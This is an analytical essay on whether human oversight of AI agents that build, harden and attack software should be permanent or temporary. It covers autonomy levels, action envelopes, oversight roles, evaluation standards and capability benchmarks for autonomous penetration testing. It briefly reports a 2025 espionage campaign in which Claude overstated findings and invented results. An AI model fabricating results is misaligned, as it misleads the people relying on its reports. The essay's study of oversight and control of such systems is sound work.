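# Should human oversight of AI-driven security testing be permanent or temporary?

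## How AI builds, hardens and attacks software, and where people oversee it

AI-driven security testing uses AI models to attack software, with the owner's permission, to find weaknesses a real attacker could use. It is a form of penetration testing, which specialists have long done largely by hand, over days or weeks. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and operates tools to carry it out, can now run the whole test. Human oversight of such a system means that people can limit, check, interrupt or answer for what it does.

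### Three jobs, one kind of model

Security work on software divides into three jobs. A builder writes the code. A defender hardens it, which means changing the software or its configuration to make it harder to attack, for example by writing a patch for a known flaw. The defender also monitors the software once it is running. A breaker attacks it to find flaws the other two overlooked. This division is old, and it is useful because one person may catch what another missed.

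One family of AI models can now build, harden and attack software, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service whose agents review source code, attack the running application and write repairs for the flaws they find. Free tools do similar work. Help Net Security's *PentAGI* describes an open-source testing system that runs on general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, so the same model could write a checkout page and then test it. AI systems can also find and patch flaws without human involvement. They did so in real open-source code during the 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest held by the US defence research agency DARPA, which barred human interaction in the final.

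### One test from start to finish

Before an AI agent tests a retailer's online shop, someone at the company has to set the scope, meaning the systems the test may touch and the actions it may take. AWS's *Create a penetration test* describes the choices involved. The retailer names the web domains to attack and lists paths that the agent must leave alone, such as a page that deletes accounts. It can also exclude whole categories of risk. Outside services that the agent may pass through but not attack, such as a payment processor or a login provider, go on a separate list. The retailer also supplies a login, which AWS advises should have an ordinary user's access, not an administrator's.

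The service attacks only domains that the customer has verified they own, as described in AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing*. A domain's owner may still lack permission to attack everything behind it, since the site may run on somebody else's servers, and AWS tells customers to confirm their authorisation before they launch a test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), an industry standard for judging the results of AI penetration tests, goes further and requires a written declaration of who authorised the test, on what legal or contractual basis, for which systems and during which hours. Where relevant, the declaration must also give emergency contacts and state whether the company's own defenders know about the test, so that they can tell it from a real attack.

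All of this is human judgement, and a mistake here affects the whole run. If the retailer forgets to exclude the page that deletes accounts, an agent can delete accounts without leaving its scope.

The agent then maps the target. Help Net Security's *DarkMoon*, an article on another open-source testing platform, describes the usual order, in which the system finds running services, identifies the software behind them and sends in sub-agents that specialise in that software. The system can add another sub-agent after a later discovery, so nobody knows the full course of the test when it starts. A person watching at this stage can check whether the map goes outside the scope or leaves out part of the shop.

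From the map, the agent forms a hypothesis, such as that one customer can open another customer's order history, then plans a way to test it and tries it. PentAGI divides the work among a researcher agent, a developer agent that plans the attack and an executor agent that runs commands inside an isolated container. In DarkMoon, the language model cannot run commands directly. It sends requests to a control layer, which offers a fixed list of approved tools. This list is also a form of oversight, because people approve the tools before the test and software enforces the list during it. A person can also approve each attempt before it happens, or watch the attempts and stop the run. AWS's instructions provide for monitoring a test that may take several hours.

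The model's supplier can also interrupt the work, even when the retailer has authorised it. Help Net Security reported that in DarkMoon's own trials, Anthropic's safety filters interfered with Claude Opus 4.8 partway through an assessment, while the older Opus 4.6 finished without interruption. Such a halt limits what the agent does, but it also leaves part of the shop untested, and the retailer needs to know which part.

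Next the agent checks the result. The Cloud Security Alliance calls an odd response from the shop only an observation. It becomes a validated finding once the agent has demonstrated the problem, and a confirmed finding when an evaluator reproduces the problem from recorded steps without relying on the agent's account. If an attack is too destructive to repeat, the standard accepts preserved evidence from the first attempt, under strict conditions. DarkMoon labels weak signals "Unconfirmed" and attaches the commands and raw output to the findings it promotes. Its lead maintainer, Mehdi Boutayeb, told Help Net Security that the aim is to reduce the sorting analysts do by hand while keeping their validation in place.

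The final stages are reporting and repair. AWS's service gives each finding a severity rating and steps to reproduce it. If the retailer turns the option on, the service also submits a fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that the retailer's developers can accept or reject. Someone still has to decide whether to apply the fix, because it might break the checkout, or the flaw might be minor enough to leave until after the holiday season. After a fix is applied, a proper retest repeats the recorded steps. The Cloud Security Alliance does not accept an agent's failure to find the flaw a second time as proof of repair, because two runs of the same agent on the same target can find different flaws.

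Cost affects how much of this work people will keep doing. Boutayeb estimated the model fees for a typical web application assessment at about ten dollars, while consultants charge thousands of dollars a day. At that price a company can test far more often, and the human steps are likely to become the slowest and most expensive part of testing.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

A person is in the loop when they approve each action before the system takes it. They are on the loop when they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop when they learn of actions afterwards, if at all. Ghanem uses these distinctions in a scale of five autonomy levels. The examples from L1 upwards follow Ghanem's placements, which are based on criteria such as whether anyone can undo the action.

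| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | A person does the work; the AI may supply information | A tester examines the shop's login page by hand |
| L1, advisory | The AI proposes; a person decides and acts | The AI flags odd behaviour in a factory's control system; an engineer works out what it means |
| L2, approved action by action | The AI prepares an action and carries it out once a person approves | The AI attacks the live shop after a person authorises that target |
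| L3, autonomous within set limits | The AI acts alone inside limits fixed beforehand; a person can halt it and audits a sample | The AI attacks an isolated copy of the shop with no outside network access |
| L4, fully autonomous | The AI acts; people hear of it afterwards or not at all | The AI feeds malformed input to a program in a sealed test environment, to see whether it crashes |

The step from L2 to L3 matters most. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* (2026), a guide by the security practitioner Lenny Zeltser, uses nearly the same five levels and calls this step the biggest jump in authority, because L3 is the first level at which the AI acts without a person approving each action. Ghanem thinks that most disputes about human oversight are really about which of these two levels people mean. At L3 a person still decides what the machine may do, but does so in advance by authorising an action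 envelope, which is a bounded class of actions that the machine may take alone. For the retailer's test copy, the envelope might permit any attack on the copy, block all traffic to the outside and expire at six in the evening.

Real products are harder to place than the table suggests. With AWS's service, the customer approves the targets and limits, starts the run and then monitors it. This is L3 if an "action" is a single request to the website, but it could pass for L2 if an action is the testing of one target. Ghanem's listed control for attacks on live systems is indeed authorisation per target, with a time limit and someone able to stop the attack. A promise that a person approves every action therefore means little unless we know how much an action covers. It also means little if the person approves without thinking. Ghanem's definition of L2 requires the person to see the evidence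 and the AI's uncertainty, and to form a view before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The labels also vary between standards. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes software security guidance, has a draft standard for autonomous penetration testing with four levels, from L1 "Assisted" to L4 "Autonomous", so an "L2" in a sales brochure may not be Ghanem's L2. The Cloud Security Alliance's "agent-only" class rules out only human help with the analysis. People must still monitor the agent and be able to stop it, and the standard applies those duties most strictly to this class. A product could therefore be correctly labelled "agent-only" and be L3 on Ghanem's scale, although the name suggests L4.

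"The human" in these schemes is also more than one person. Ghanem separates three roles:

- The operator approves or performs individual actions, and needs both the skill to judge them and the time to do so. At the retailer, this is the engineer who authorises an attack on the live shop.
- The supervisor watches the run as a whole, can halt it, adjusts the envelope within company policy and audits samples afterwards. This person needs a view across many actions more than depth on any one.
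- The accountable owner sets the requirements, decides which kinds of action may run at L3 or L4, accepts the risk that remains and answers for the results. Ghanem wants this person to be independent of the team that builds or runs the models.

Operators work at L0 through L2, and supervisors mainly at L3. At L4 only the accountable owner remains, answering for the outcome although nobody was watching when it happened. So a company that says it has taken people out of its security testing may have dropped the approvals but kept the ability to stop a test and an accountable owner, or it may have kept only the owner.

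### Ten findings

Most arguments about whether AI testing needs supervision depend on how often the AI is wrong. It can report a flaw that does not exist or cannot be exploited, or it can overstate how serious a real flaw is. Suppose the agent reports ten flaws in the shop, and the retailer's engineers reproduce seven by repeating the recorded steps. The other three, which do not exist or could not be exploited, are false positives. The valid rate, the share of reported findings that are real, is 70%. One of the seven proves much less serious than the agent rated it. It is still a real flaw, and the Cloud Security Alliance requires testers to count overstated findings separately from false positives.

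Now suppose the shop had twelve real flaws. The agent found seven and missed five, where a miss is a real flaw that the tester or reviewer does not report. Nobody could tell from the ten findings that those five exist. A more cautious agent that reported only its three surest findings, all of them real, would have a valid rate of 100% and nine misses. A high valid rate saves the engineers time, but the shop may still be unsafe because of flaws the agent didn't report.

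Unless researchers planted the flaws themselves, usually nobody knows that there were twelve. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore does not let a vendor present a report with few or no findings as evidence of complete coverage. The vendor has to state what the agent tested and what it left out. For the strongest claims, the vendor also has to measure coverage against a list of the shop's parts that does not come from the agent alone. If an agent finds only 40 of the shop's 50 pages and tests all 40, its log may look thorough even though ten pages are untested.

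The engineers who sorted the seven from the three performed an independent check, meaning a test whose errors do not come from the same source as those of the system being checked. If a second copy of the same model had read the ten write-ups and agreed with every one, the retailer would have learned very little. The Cloud Security Alliance rules out such agreement as confirmation, even from a different model, because agreement between parts of a testing system is not an observation of the target. A component that repeats the request and reads the shop's actual reply has at least observed the target, but stronger claims also need evidence that comes by a route the testing system does not control alone.

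An independent check need not be human. Ghanem accepts that a conventional analysis tool, which applies fixed rules and was not trained on the model's data, can be independent for the kinds of flaw it covers. A person who reads the AI's verdict before agreeing with it may not be providing an independent check. Some of the apparent need for human oversight could therefore be a need for checks that make different mistakes from the AI's, and machines might one day supply those checks. The need for someone to decide what the shop is supposed to do, and to take responsibility when a test goes wrong, is separate.

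Should people always be able to limit, check and stop AI that builds, hardens and attacks software, and be responsible for what it does, or only until there is good evidence that it can work safely without them?

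## What "permanent" and "temporary" mean, and who holds which view

Two people can give opposite answers to that question and still agree on everything they would do. Suppose the retailer's head of security calls human oversight of AI testing permanent, meaning that somebody at the company will always have to answer for a test that takes the shop offline. Her lead engineer calls it temporary, meaning that he expects to stop approving each attack by hand within two years. Both could be right, and they disagree only if they mean the same kind of oversight. Even then, it matters why each of them wants it and what would end it.

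### Which oversight?

XBOW, which sells autonomous penetration testing, relies on the difference between an operator and a supervisor without stating it. In *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, an undated guide on its website, the company writes that human testers "will always play a role". It later adds that keeping a human in the loop is becoming "increasingly unnecessary" and can even be a liability, because attackers who use AI don't pause for approval.

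XBOW uses "human in the loop" to mean a tester who must approve the AI's work at every stage. The tester confirms that suspected flaws are real and within scope, reviews attacks before the AI may proceed with them, and revises the final report. XBOW expects that job to shrink. It recommends that people help set the scope and guardrails, review results and handle unusual cases while the agents run continuously. XBOW therefore appears to treat approval at every stage as temporary but human supervision as lasting.

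### Reasons that can expire

A reason for oversight is contingent if it depends on how well current systems perform, such as "AI agents make too many mistakes". A reason is standing if better performance would not remove it, such as "someone entitled to consent must consent before anybody attacks this server".

For a current example of a contingent reason, take the review described in Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026). Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, went through 111 studies and found that agents often lose track of machines, passwords and permissions when an attack moves from one stage to the next. They cite a benchmark on which complete testing pipelines succeeded only 31% of the time. That is a decent reason for the retailer to have an operator approve each move from one machine to another. Someone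 might go further and argue:

1. AI agents lose track of the network as an attack moves between machines.
2. An operator who approves each move will catch these mistakes.
3. Therefore an operator must always approve each move.

The word "always" appears in the conclusion but in neither premise. In one evaluation covered by the same review, a research system called Incalmo reached its targets in 37 of 40 test networks, while the best system compared with it did so in 3. These were laboratory networks, and real company networks may be much harder. But if such results held up in real companies, the first premise would be false there, and the approval rule would remain in force after the reason for it had gone.

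A defender of permanent oversight has to show that AI will always make mistakes that a person would catch and no other affordable check would. It isn't enough that AI will probably always make some mistakes, because people make mistakes too. The stronger claim is a forecast about future machines, future tools and human attention, and a list of what agents get wrong in 2026 can't establish it.

Standing reasons avoid this problem, since even a flawless agent would need the payment processor's permission before attacking it. But a standing reason supports only the kind of oversight it is about. The need for consent justifies having someone authorise the test, but not having an engineer click "approve" on each of several thousand requests within it. Ghanem, who argues that people must keep accountability, a last-resort halt and authority over what the software should do, says that none of these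 requires a person to approve individual actions.

A "standing" reason for human oversight can end if a legislature changes the law, but not through improvements in the AI alone. Ghanem bases accountability on present law, which assigns responsibility for an AI system to a named person or organisation. He accepts that a jurisdiction could choose otherwise, and that he would then have to make the argument again.

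### Until a date, or until a condition

"Temporary" is ambiguous too. The retailer could plan to end approvals on 1 January 2029, or once the agent has completed, say, 200 runs on the test copy without leaving its scope. The date will arrive whether or not the agent has improved. The condition might be met next spring or never. If it is never met, the approvals will continue indefinitely, even though the company called them temporary.

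A condition has to be specific enough for someone to check. "When the technology is mature" is too vague, because people will disagree about when that is, and those who most want to cut the cost of approvals will tend to say it has been met first. An agent that has met a condition can also stop meeting it. Ghanem wants companies to measure how far an AI checker's errors overlap with those of the AI it checks, and to repeat the measurement whenever either model is updated. By the same logic, 200 clean runs are much weaker evidence for the retailer if its supplier replaces the model before the next run. Approvals might therefore end and later return.

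Many writers on the subject give neither a date nor a condition. Peapell (2026) promises in the subtitle of *Human-led, AI-assisted testing* to explain why AI won't replace penetration testers "...yet". XBOW writes "always", but also writes on the same page that humans will play a role "for the foreseeable future". It bases the "always" on human creativity, experience and grasp of how a business works. A better AI might erode those advantages, so "for the foreseeable future" is probably the more defensible phrase.

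### The "autonomous" tester whose work people reviewed

XBOW had earlier made the bolder claim that its system was "fully autonomous" and needed no human input. The system had generated 1,060 findings and reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their software. Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, objected that, by XBOW's own account, its security team reviewed the reports before submitting them. In his view, this review showed that even an "autonomous" bug hunter needed people to confirm that its findings were real.

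XBOW gave a different reason for the review: complying with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. If the review was meant to catch false positives, XBOW could drop it once other checks caught them just as well. XBOW had already built automatic "validators" for this. When the AI flagged a possible way for an attacker to plant a script in a web page, for example, a validator opened the page in a browser to see whether the script ran. If the review was meant to satisfy HackerOne, it would have to continue until HackerOne changed its policy, however accurate the system became. Both reasons may have applied. It would help to know how many findings the reviewers threw out, but Mayoral-Vilches gives no figure.

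XBOW's claim could also be true of one action but not another. The AI may have attacked without human approval but needed it before a report went out.

Mayoral-Vilches uses the case to support a scale of autonomy adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation:

- At Level 0 a person works without any tools, which he regards as practically impossible.
- At Level 1 a person makes every decision and uses conventional hacking tools.
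- At Level 2 the AI suggests a plan and a person carries it out.
- At Level 3 the AI runs complete attacks in well-defined situations, and a person handles unusual cases and checks the results.
- At Level 4 the AI aims to cover the whole job, including fixes, with as little human intervention as possible, though people still oversee it.
- At Level 5 the AI does everything in all conditions without people.

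Mayoral-Vilches places the most advanced systems, including XBOW's, at Levels 3 to 4. His levels don't correspond to Ghanem's L0 to L4, because he mostly ranks tools by what they can do, while Ghanem records what people have allowed a system to do. For example, a retailer could buy a Level 4 tool and run it at L2, with an engineer approving every target.

Level 5 depends on both what a system can do and what people allow it to do. Mayoral-Vilches holds that a system doesn't qualify if a person can veto it at any point, even if that person reviews the work only later. An agent that never made a mistake would therefore fall short of Level 5 if the retailer insisted on reading its findings before acting on them. So the absence of Level 5 systems doesn't by itself show that the technology is inadequate.

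This may explain why Mayoral-Vilches seems to give two answers. He calls Level 5 "aspirational" and thinks it may remain theoretical because of the ethical, legal and strategic complications of security work, but he later writes that full autonomy "may well be attainable in the coming years". The two statements are consistent if machines may soon be able to do the whole job but people keep refusing to let them do it unchecked. He doesn't draw that distinction himself, and his reasons for oversight include both temporary and lasting ones. AI still struggles to judge how serious a flaw is, a limitation that could change. Somebody also has to decide how to disclose a critical flaw responsibly, which looks more like a lasting reason.

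### Four positions

**One view is that testing is heading toward full autonomy.** A 2026 opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, based on its writer's trials of many AI testing tools side by side with human testers, concludes that this is "the beginning of the end of human pen testing". The writer found the tools much faster than people and at least as accurate, though the piece gives no error rates to support this. It also says the tools sometimes invent findings and struggle with mobile apps. The writer expects people to remain involved "for some time yet", mainly because clients will need persuading and compliance frameworks will take years to catch up. On this view the remaining oversight is mostly temporary, because the writer expects the technical problems to be solved and customers and regulators to follow.

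**Autonomy has to be earned.** Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI agents in general, in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors. They argue that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and should instead make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible the action is. If the agents prove reliable, operators can relax the approvals, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". When supervision could be withdrawn, and what track record would justify it, is a large, separate question.

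Only the approvals are temporary in this scheme. Bengio and colleagues also want people to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and they set no end date for this. They cite research by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupted them more often. Users who came to trust an agent seem to have shifted from approving its actions towards interrupting them. The research covered agents in general use, so it is only suggestive for security testing, where an interruption may come too late to save a live database.

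**People keep a small permanent role.** Ghanem agrees that many approvals can go, and that machines can do much of the independent checking. He disagrees with the first two positions about how far a good record can reduce the human role. Even if an agent had a perfect record, people would keep the three functions he reserves for them. A simple watchdog program outside the AI's control could trigger even the halt, provided that a person was responsible for the decision to trust the watchdog and set its thresholds. The permanent role might therefore take little time. A supporter of full autonomy could perhaps accept it, since the Infosecurity Magazine writer's own description of an AI test still has a person choosing the target and supplying the login.

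**Nobody should build fully autonomous agents.** Mitchell and colleagues take this view in their 2025 paper, *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. For security testing, the Cloud Security Alliance has published requirements under which an AI testing system "must not be fully autonomous". It must have an emergency stop, and a person must approve any action that is ambiguous, high-risk or taken after the system has broken in. A system that met these requirements could still do a lot of its work without approval, which would put that part of the work at L3 on Ghanem's scale.

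These positions are easier to tell apart when applied to a specific case, such as an overnight test in a sealed environment. Suppose the AI feeds malformed input to a copy of the checkout program, as in Ghanem's example of L4, with nobody watching. The Infosecurity Magazine writer would presumably not object. Bengio and colleagues would want a record of reliability and a way to interrupt the run. Ghanem would allow it if someone were accountable for the result. A strict opponent of full autonomy would have to object, although programs called fuzzers have run unattended in this way for years. The opponent could reasonably reply that "fully autonomous" means something more open-ended, such as an agent that chooses its own targets, but would then have to give up the claim that every unsupervised action is unacceptable.

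None of the three positions detailed here requires a person to approve every action permanently, and the fourth opposes only full autonomy. The harder disagreements are about whether anyone has to watch the system, and whether a person must always be able to stop it and be accountable for it.

### What testers say, and what their employers sell

Testers are wary of unsupervised AI. IT Brew's *Almost all pen testers use AI* (2026) reports a survey that Cobalt conducted in September with the research firm Omdia. 98% of penetration testers said they used AI at least a little, but only 2% were comfortable with letting it turn a known exploit into a multi-step attack without supervision.

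Cobalt sells penetration tests, and its customers pay partly for human testers, so it benefits from the result. IT Brew doesn't give the number of people surveyed, so the 2% is hard to weigh. In a sample of 100, it would be two people. The question was also narrower than IT Brew's headline that only 2% trust AI "to operate without oversight". A tester willing to let an agent attack alone while a supervisor watched would still have to answer no. The testers were also describing what makes them comfortable now, which tells us little about whether they think supervision should be permanent.

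Cobalt's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollmann, told IT Brew that the 2% "probably aren't the best pen testers". He also said that training a fully autonomous testing tool still takes a very large amount of data. That reason may not always hold, and it comes from a company with an interest in human testing.

Opinion can also change quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) covers two earlier Cobalt surveys, each of around 450 security professionals. The share of organisations relying entirely on AI automation for testing fell from 29% in 2025 to 9% in 2026, and 78% of respondents said fully automated scanners had missed critical flaws. If organisations cut back because of missed flaws, better scanners could reverse the decline.

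Testing companies' own rules are consistent with Cobalt's survey. CREST, which accredits such companies, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate particular attackers, with a focus on financial services. According to Help Net Security's *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (2026), none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question lets AI carry out testing autonomously, while one commercial provider does. This is stronger evidence than a question about comfort because it concerns what companies permit, although the sample is small and these providers also sell human expertise. CREST also found that 62% of respondents thought autonomous testing actions clearly needed the client's explicit approval. That concern is about consent, so making the AI more accurate would not resolve it.

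Most of the companies that favour human supervision sell it. Cobalt promises in its marketing for *autonomous pentest* that its testers "direct and supervise every engagement", and in *humans over hype* it dismisses a tool that nobody directs as "unsupervised AI". Two weeks after publishing its survey, Cobalt launched a service that offers "expert judgment at every step", as covered in Help Net Security's *Cobalt pairs AI scanning with expert validation between scheduled pentests* (2026). Kaplan (2026), the chief executive of Synack, argues in *Agentic AI Pen Testing* that testing should be "AI‑first and human‑validated", which is the kind of testing Synack sells.

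The other side has financial interests too. XBOW gains if customers see manual approval as slow and dangerous. The AI developers who contributed to the Singapore Consensus sell agents, which are worth more to customers who can let them run unsupervised. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics and helps develop CAI, an open-source testing system with a human supervisor, so he is criticising a rival approach when he criticises XBOW's claims.

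None of this shows that anyone is wrong. XBOW's promise that humans will always have a role could help its sales by reassuring buyers who are nervous about letting an AI attack their live systems. So the promise doesn't clearly deserve the extra weight given to statements made against the speaker's own interest.

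## The argument that full autonomy is the natural endpoint

Many people expect human oversight to fade out by itself. Ghanem, who disagrees, calls this the prevailing view. They reason that if AI can help a tester, it can run the whole test. Each step toward automation looks like a small extension of the last, so the process seems to lead to a system that runs without human involvement.

The argument behind this expectation is better than the slogans suggest. In its strongest form it runs:

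1. AI systems keep getting better at building, hardening and attacking software, and will overtake the people who supervise them.
2. Attackers act at machine speed, so a defender who waits for a person will lose.
3. Every point at which a person must approve something (a human gate) costs time and money.
4. Machines can do the checking that people do now.
5. Therefore human oversight should lapse as performance improves.

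Supporters of full autonomy have to show only that human oversight will eventually add less value than it costs, not that machines will be flawless. Nobody employs a clerk to redo a calculator's sums, although calculators can break.

### Two contests without people

DARPA first tested full autonomy in 2016 with its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found, exploited and patched flaws within seconds, without human involvement. *Rise of the HaCRS* (2017) reports that the machines exploited only 20 of the 87 vulnerable programs. The winning machine, Mayhem, then entered a hacking contest against human teams and came last. *Rise of the HaCRS* proposed giving such machines human assistants.

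The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025, was a much harder test than the 2016 contest, in which machines attacked programs on an operating system built for the event. Seven teams' systems spent around 143 hours searching real open-source software into which the organisers had planted flaws. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the systems' code and the contest's records. Teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

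DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37%. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied 11 patches for these. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched. On average, a team submitted a patch in 45 minutes.

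People often quote two of the contest's figures in misleading ways. One is the claim that the systems patched 68% of the flaws they found. DARPA's announcement says this in one place, and Ghanem repeats it, but the systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 found. The other is the average cost of $152 a task, which is not the price of a repaired flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a patch, a proof that a flaw exists, a judgement on somebody else's bug report, or a bundle linking these together. The seven teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw patched, though that overstates the price for a single user because the teams duplicated much of each other's work.

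The 54 flaws are also the combined total of seven systems. The winner, Atlantis, found 43 and received credit for patching 31, according to its builders' paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). A company that bought the best system would have been left with about half the planted flaws unrepaired.

The flaws weren't exceptionally hard to find, either. Zhang and colleagues reran the search with ordinary fuzzing alone, under ideal conditions, and found 34 of the 63. They conclude that the teams' scores differed mostly because some systems kept running and others didn't. Two strong teams stalled partway through, probably because one large project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's system ran out of memory on its main server and never recovered. An engineer with permission to restart the server might have rescued it. A supporter of full autonomy can fairly reply that these are ordinary engineering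 problems, and that freeing up disk space doesn't require a security expert to supervise the system.

### Is capability still rising?

The contest tested whether machines could find and repair flaws in source code. Breaking into a network takes longer, because the attacker has to use each success to reach the next computer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test this. It has about 20 computers, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

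In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. In later results it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had previously solved. The conditions favored the attacker because the networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with a foothold inside.

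AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI says it is unclear whether these results mark a new, faster trend. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies task length by 8, and doubling every 4.7 months by about 34.

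Newer models have continued the rise. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, which tests models' attacking skills, did this work with OpenAI.

People also cite 69.3% as the rate at which AI can now break into servers unaided. The figure comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 300 purpose-built servers. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside either one or three secure ones, and the models were given only the server's address and some standard tools. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, broke into 69.3% of the servers with one secure service and 68.7% of those with three. The lowest success rates were just above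 10%.

A model got three tries at each server, each limited to about 40 minutes or 40 steps, and one success counted as breaking in. The best model's success rate on a single try could therefore have been as low as 23%, if it succeeded only once on each server it broke into, or as high as 69%, if it succeeded on every try at those servers. Every flaw was already public, the tools included a library of ready-made attacks, and nobody defended the servers. The test ended once the model could run commands on the server, so it didn't cover moving on to other machines.

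All the models Luo and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the score probably understates what current models could do on the same servers. Among the models with a published score for general ability, those with higher scores also broke into more servers, with a correlation of 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others. If that relationship holds, models will get better at attacking as their general ability improves, even if developers never train them for it.

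*Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of PentestGPT, a well-known AI testing program. The older "human-in-the-loop" version, running the freely available model Kimi K2.5, solved one of three practice machines and completed about half the steps on the other two. The newer autonomous version, running Claude Opus 4.8, solved all three every time. Because the two versions ran different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of autonomy.

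The improvement doesn't show that removing the human helped. The person in the older version typed in the commands the model proposed and passed back the output, but was not allowed to correct the model or change its plan, so removing that person removed no oversight. The model and the surrounding software also changed at the same time, and Lovelace and colleagues decline to say what caused the improvement. The newer model probably explains some of it, since *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, 2026) found that newer models did substantially better within the same surrounding software. The samples were also tiny, at one to five trials each, and solutions to all three machines are online, where the models may have seen them in training.

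On a fourth, longer target, all three runs of the autonomous version with the newer Claude Opus 5 failed. The agent kept splitting its investigation of the same two exposed services into smaller tasks until it had used up its 60 decisions. Two of the runs included no exploitation tasks. Lovelace and colleagues suspect that planning was the obstacle, because the agent still had its earlier findings. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested six leading systems on realistic networks, likewise concludes that they are "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers".

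The first half of premise 1 is therefore true. The second half, that AI will overtake its supervisors across the whole job, is still a forecast, though a reasonable one. But these scores are of little use in deciding how much oversight an agent needs, because they count only successes. An agent that gives up without doing damage and an agent that fails by deleting the customer database both score zero, though the difference between them is mostly what a supervisor cares about.

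### When there is no time to ask

The second premise is hard to deny in some cases. Suppose an intruder logs in to the retailer's database at three in the morning with a stolen password and starts copying two million customer records at 5,000 a second, which will take less than seven minutes. The engineer on call needs fifteen minutes to wake up, log in and work out what is happening. If a monitoring agent has to wait for her permission to cut the connection, the intruder will have copied everything by the time she responds. If the agent can cut it without asking, and does so within two seconds, the intruder gets only 10,000 records.

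This example would hold even if the intruder had no AI and AI progress stopped, since a short script can copy a database. Requiring approval for each action (L2 on Ghanem's scale) is the wrong rule here.

A person can still make the decision in advance, by writing an action envelope. The retailer could authorise its agent to disconnect any one server for up to thirty minutes whenever an account copies customer records in bulk. The agent would have to phone the engineer at the same moment, and could not delete anything or touch the payment system. If the alarm were false, the shop would lose up to half an hour of trade in the middle of the night, and the retailer can decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

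This works well because the harm is bounded and the engineer can undo the action. It works less well if the intruder moves to the payment system, which the retailer excluded because disconnecting it stops every sale. The agent then has to wait for the engineer, and the delay does real damage. The retailer could keep widening the envelope to cover such cases. But if the envelope eventually says "do whatever is necessary to stop an intruder", nobody has really decided anything in advance, and the agent is effectively at L4.

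The other problem is that an attacker can exploit the envelope. Someone who learns the rule could trigger it during the busiest hour of the year, so that the retailer's own agent takes the shop offline. The retailer might allow only two automatic disconnections a day and require a person to approve any more, but a patient attacker would use up those two first. Ghanem's five criteria for how much autonomy to allow are the action's urgency, seriousness, reversibility, ease of verification and exposure to adversaries. In this case, urgency is a reason to let the agent act alone, and exposure is a reason not to.

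Still, the most urgent defensive actions are probably few and familiar, such as blocking an address, disconnecting a server or cancelling a password. People can foresee these actions and set limits on them in advance. The need for speed is a good reason not to require approval at the moment of such actions, but it is not a reason to reject L3. To justify full autonomy, urgent decisions that are impossible to foresee and too important to leave until a person arrives would have to be common. They may be one day if attackers' AI becomes inventive enough, but that is a forecast.

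Speed matters less in testing than in defence. If the retailer's agent waits an hour for permission to attack the live shop, no records are stolen as a result. The delay does matter if criminals scan each new release within minutes and the retailer doesn't test it until a day later, but standing permission to test every release on an isolated copy would remove most of that delay. Testers also have more to lose than attackers, which XBOW overlooks when it argues that attackers don't pause for approval. If a tester crashes the checkout, the retailer suffers the kind of harm the test was meant to prevent, whereas a criminal who crashes it only loses a target.

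Attackers haven't fully replaced people, either. In a 2025 espionage campaign run largely through Anthropic's Claude, the model overstated its findings and invented results, so the attackers had to check its work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls this checking a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous operations. This is also some evidence against premise 4, because the attackers had no regulator to satisfy and good reason to avoid unnecessary work. But the evidence comes from a 2025 model, and attackers don't have to wait long for better ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, got as far through "The Last Ones" as a leading commercial model released less than seven months earlier.

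### What the human gate costs

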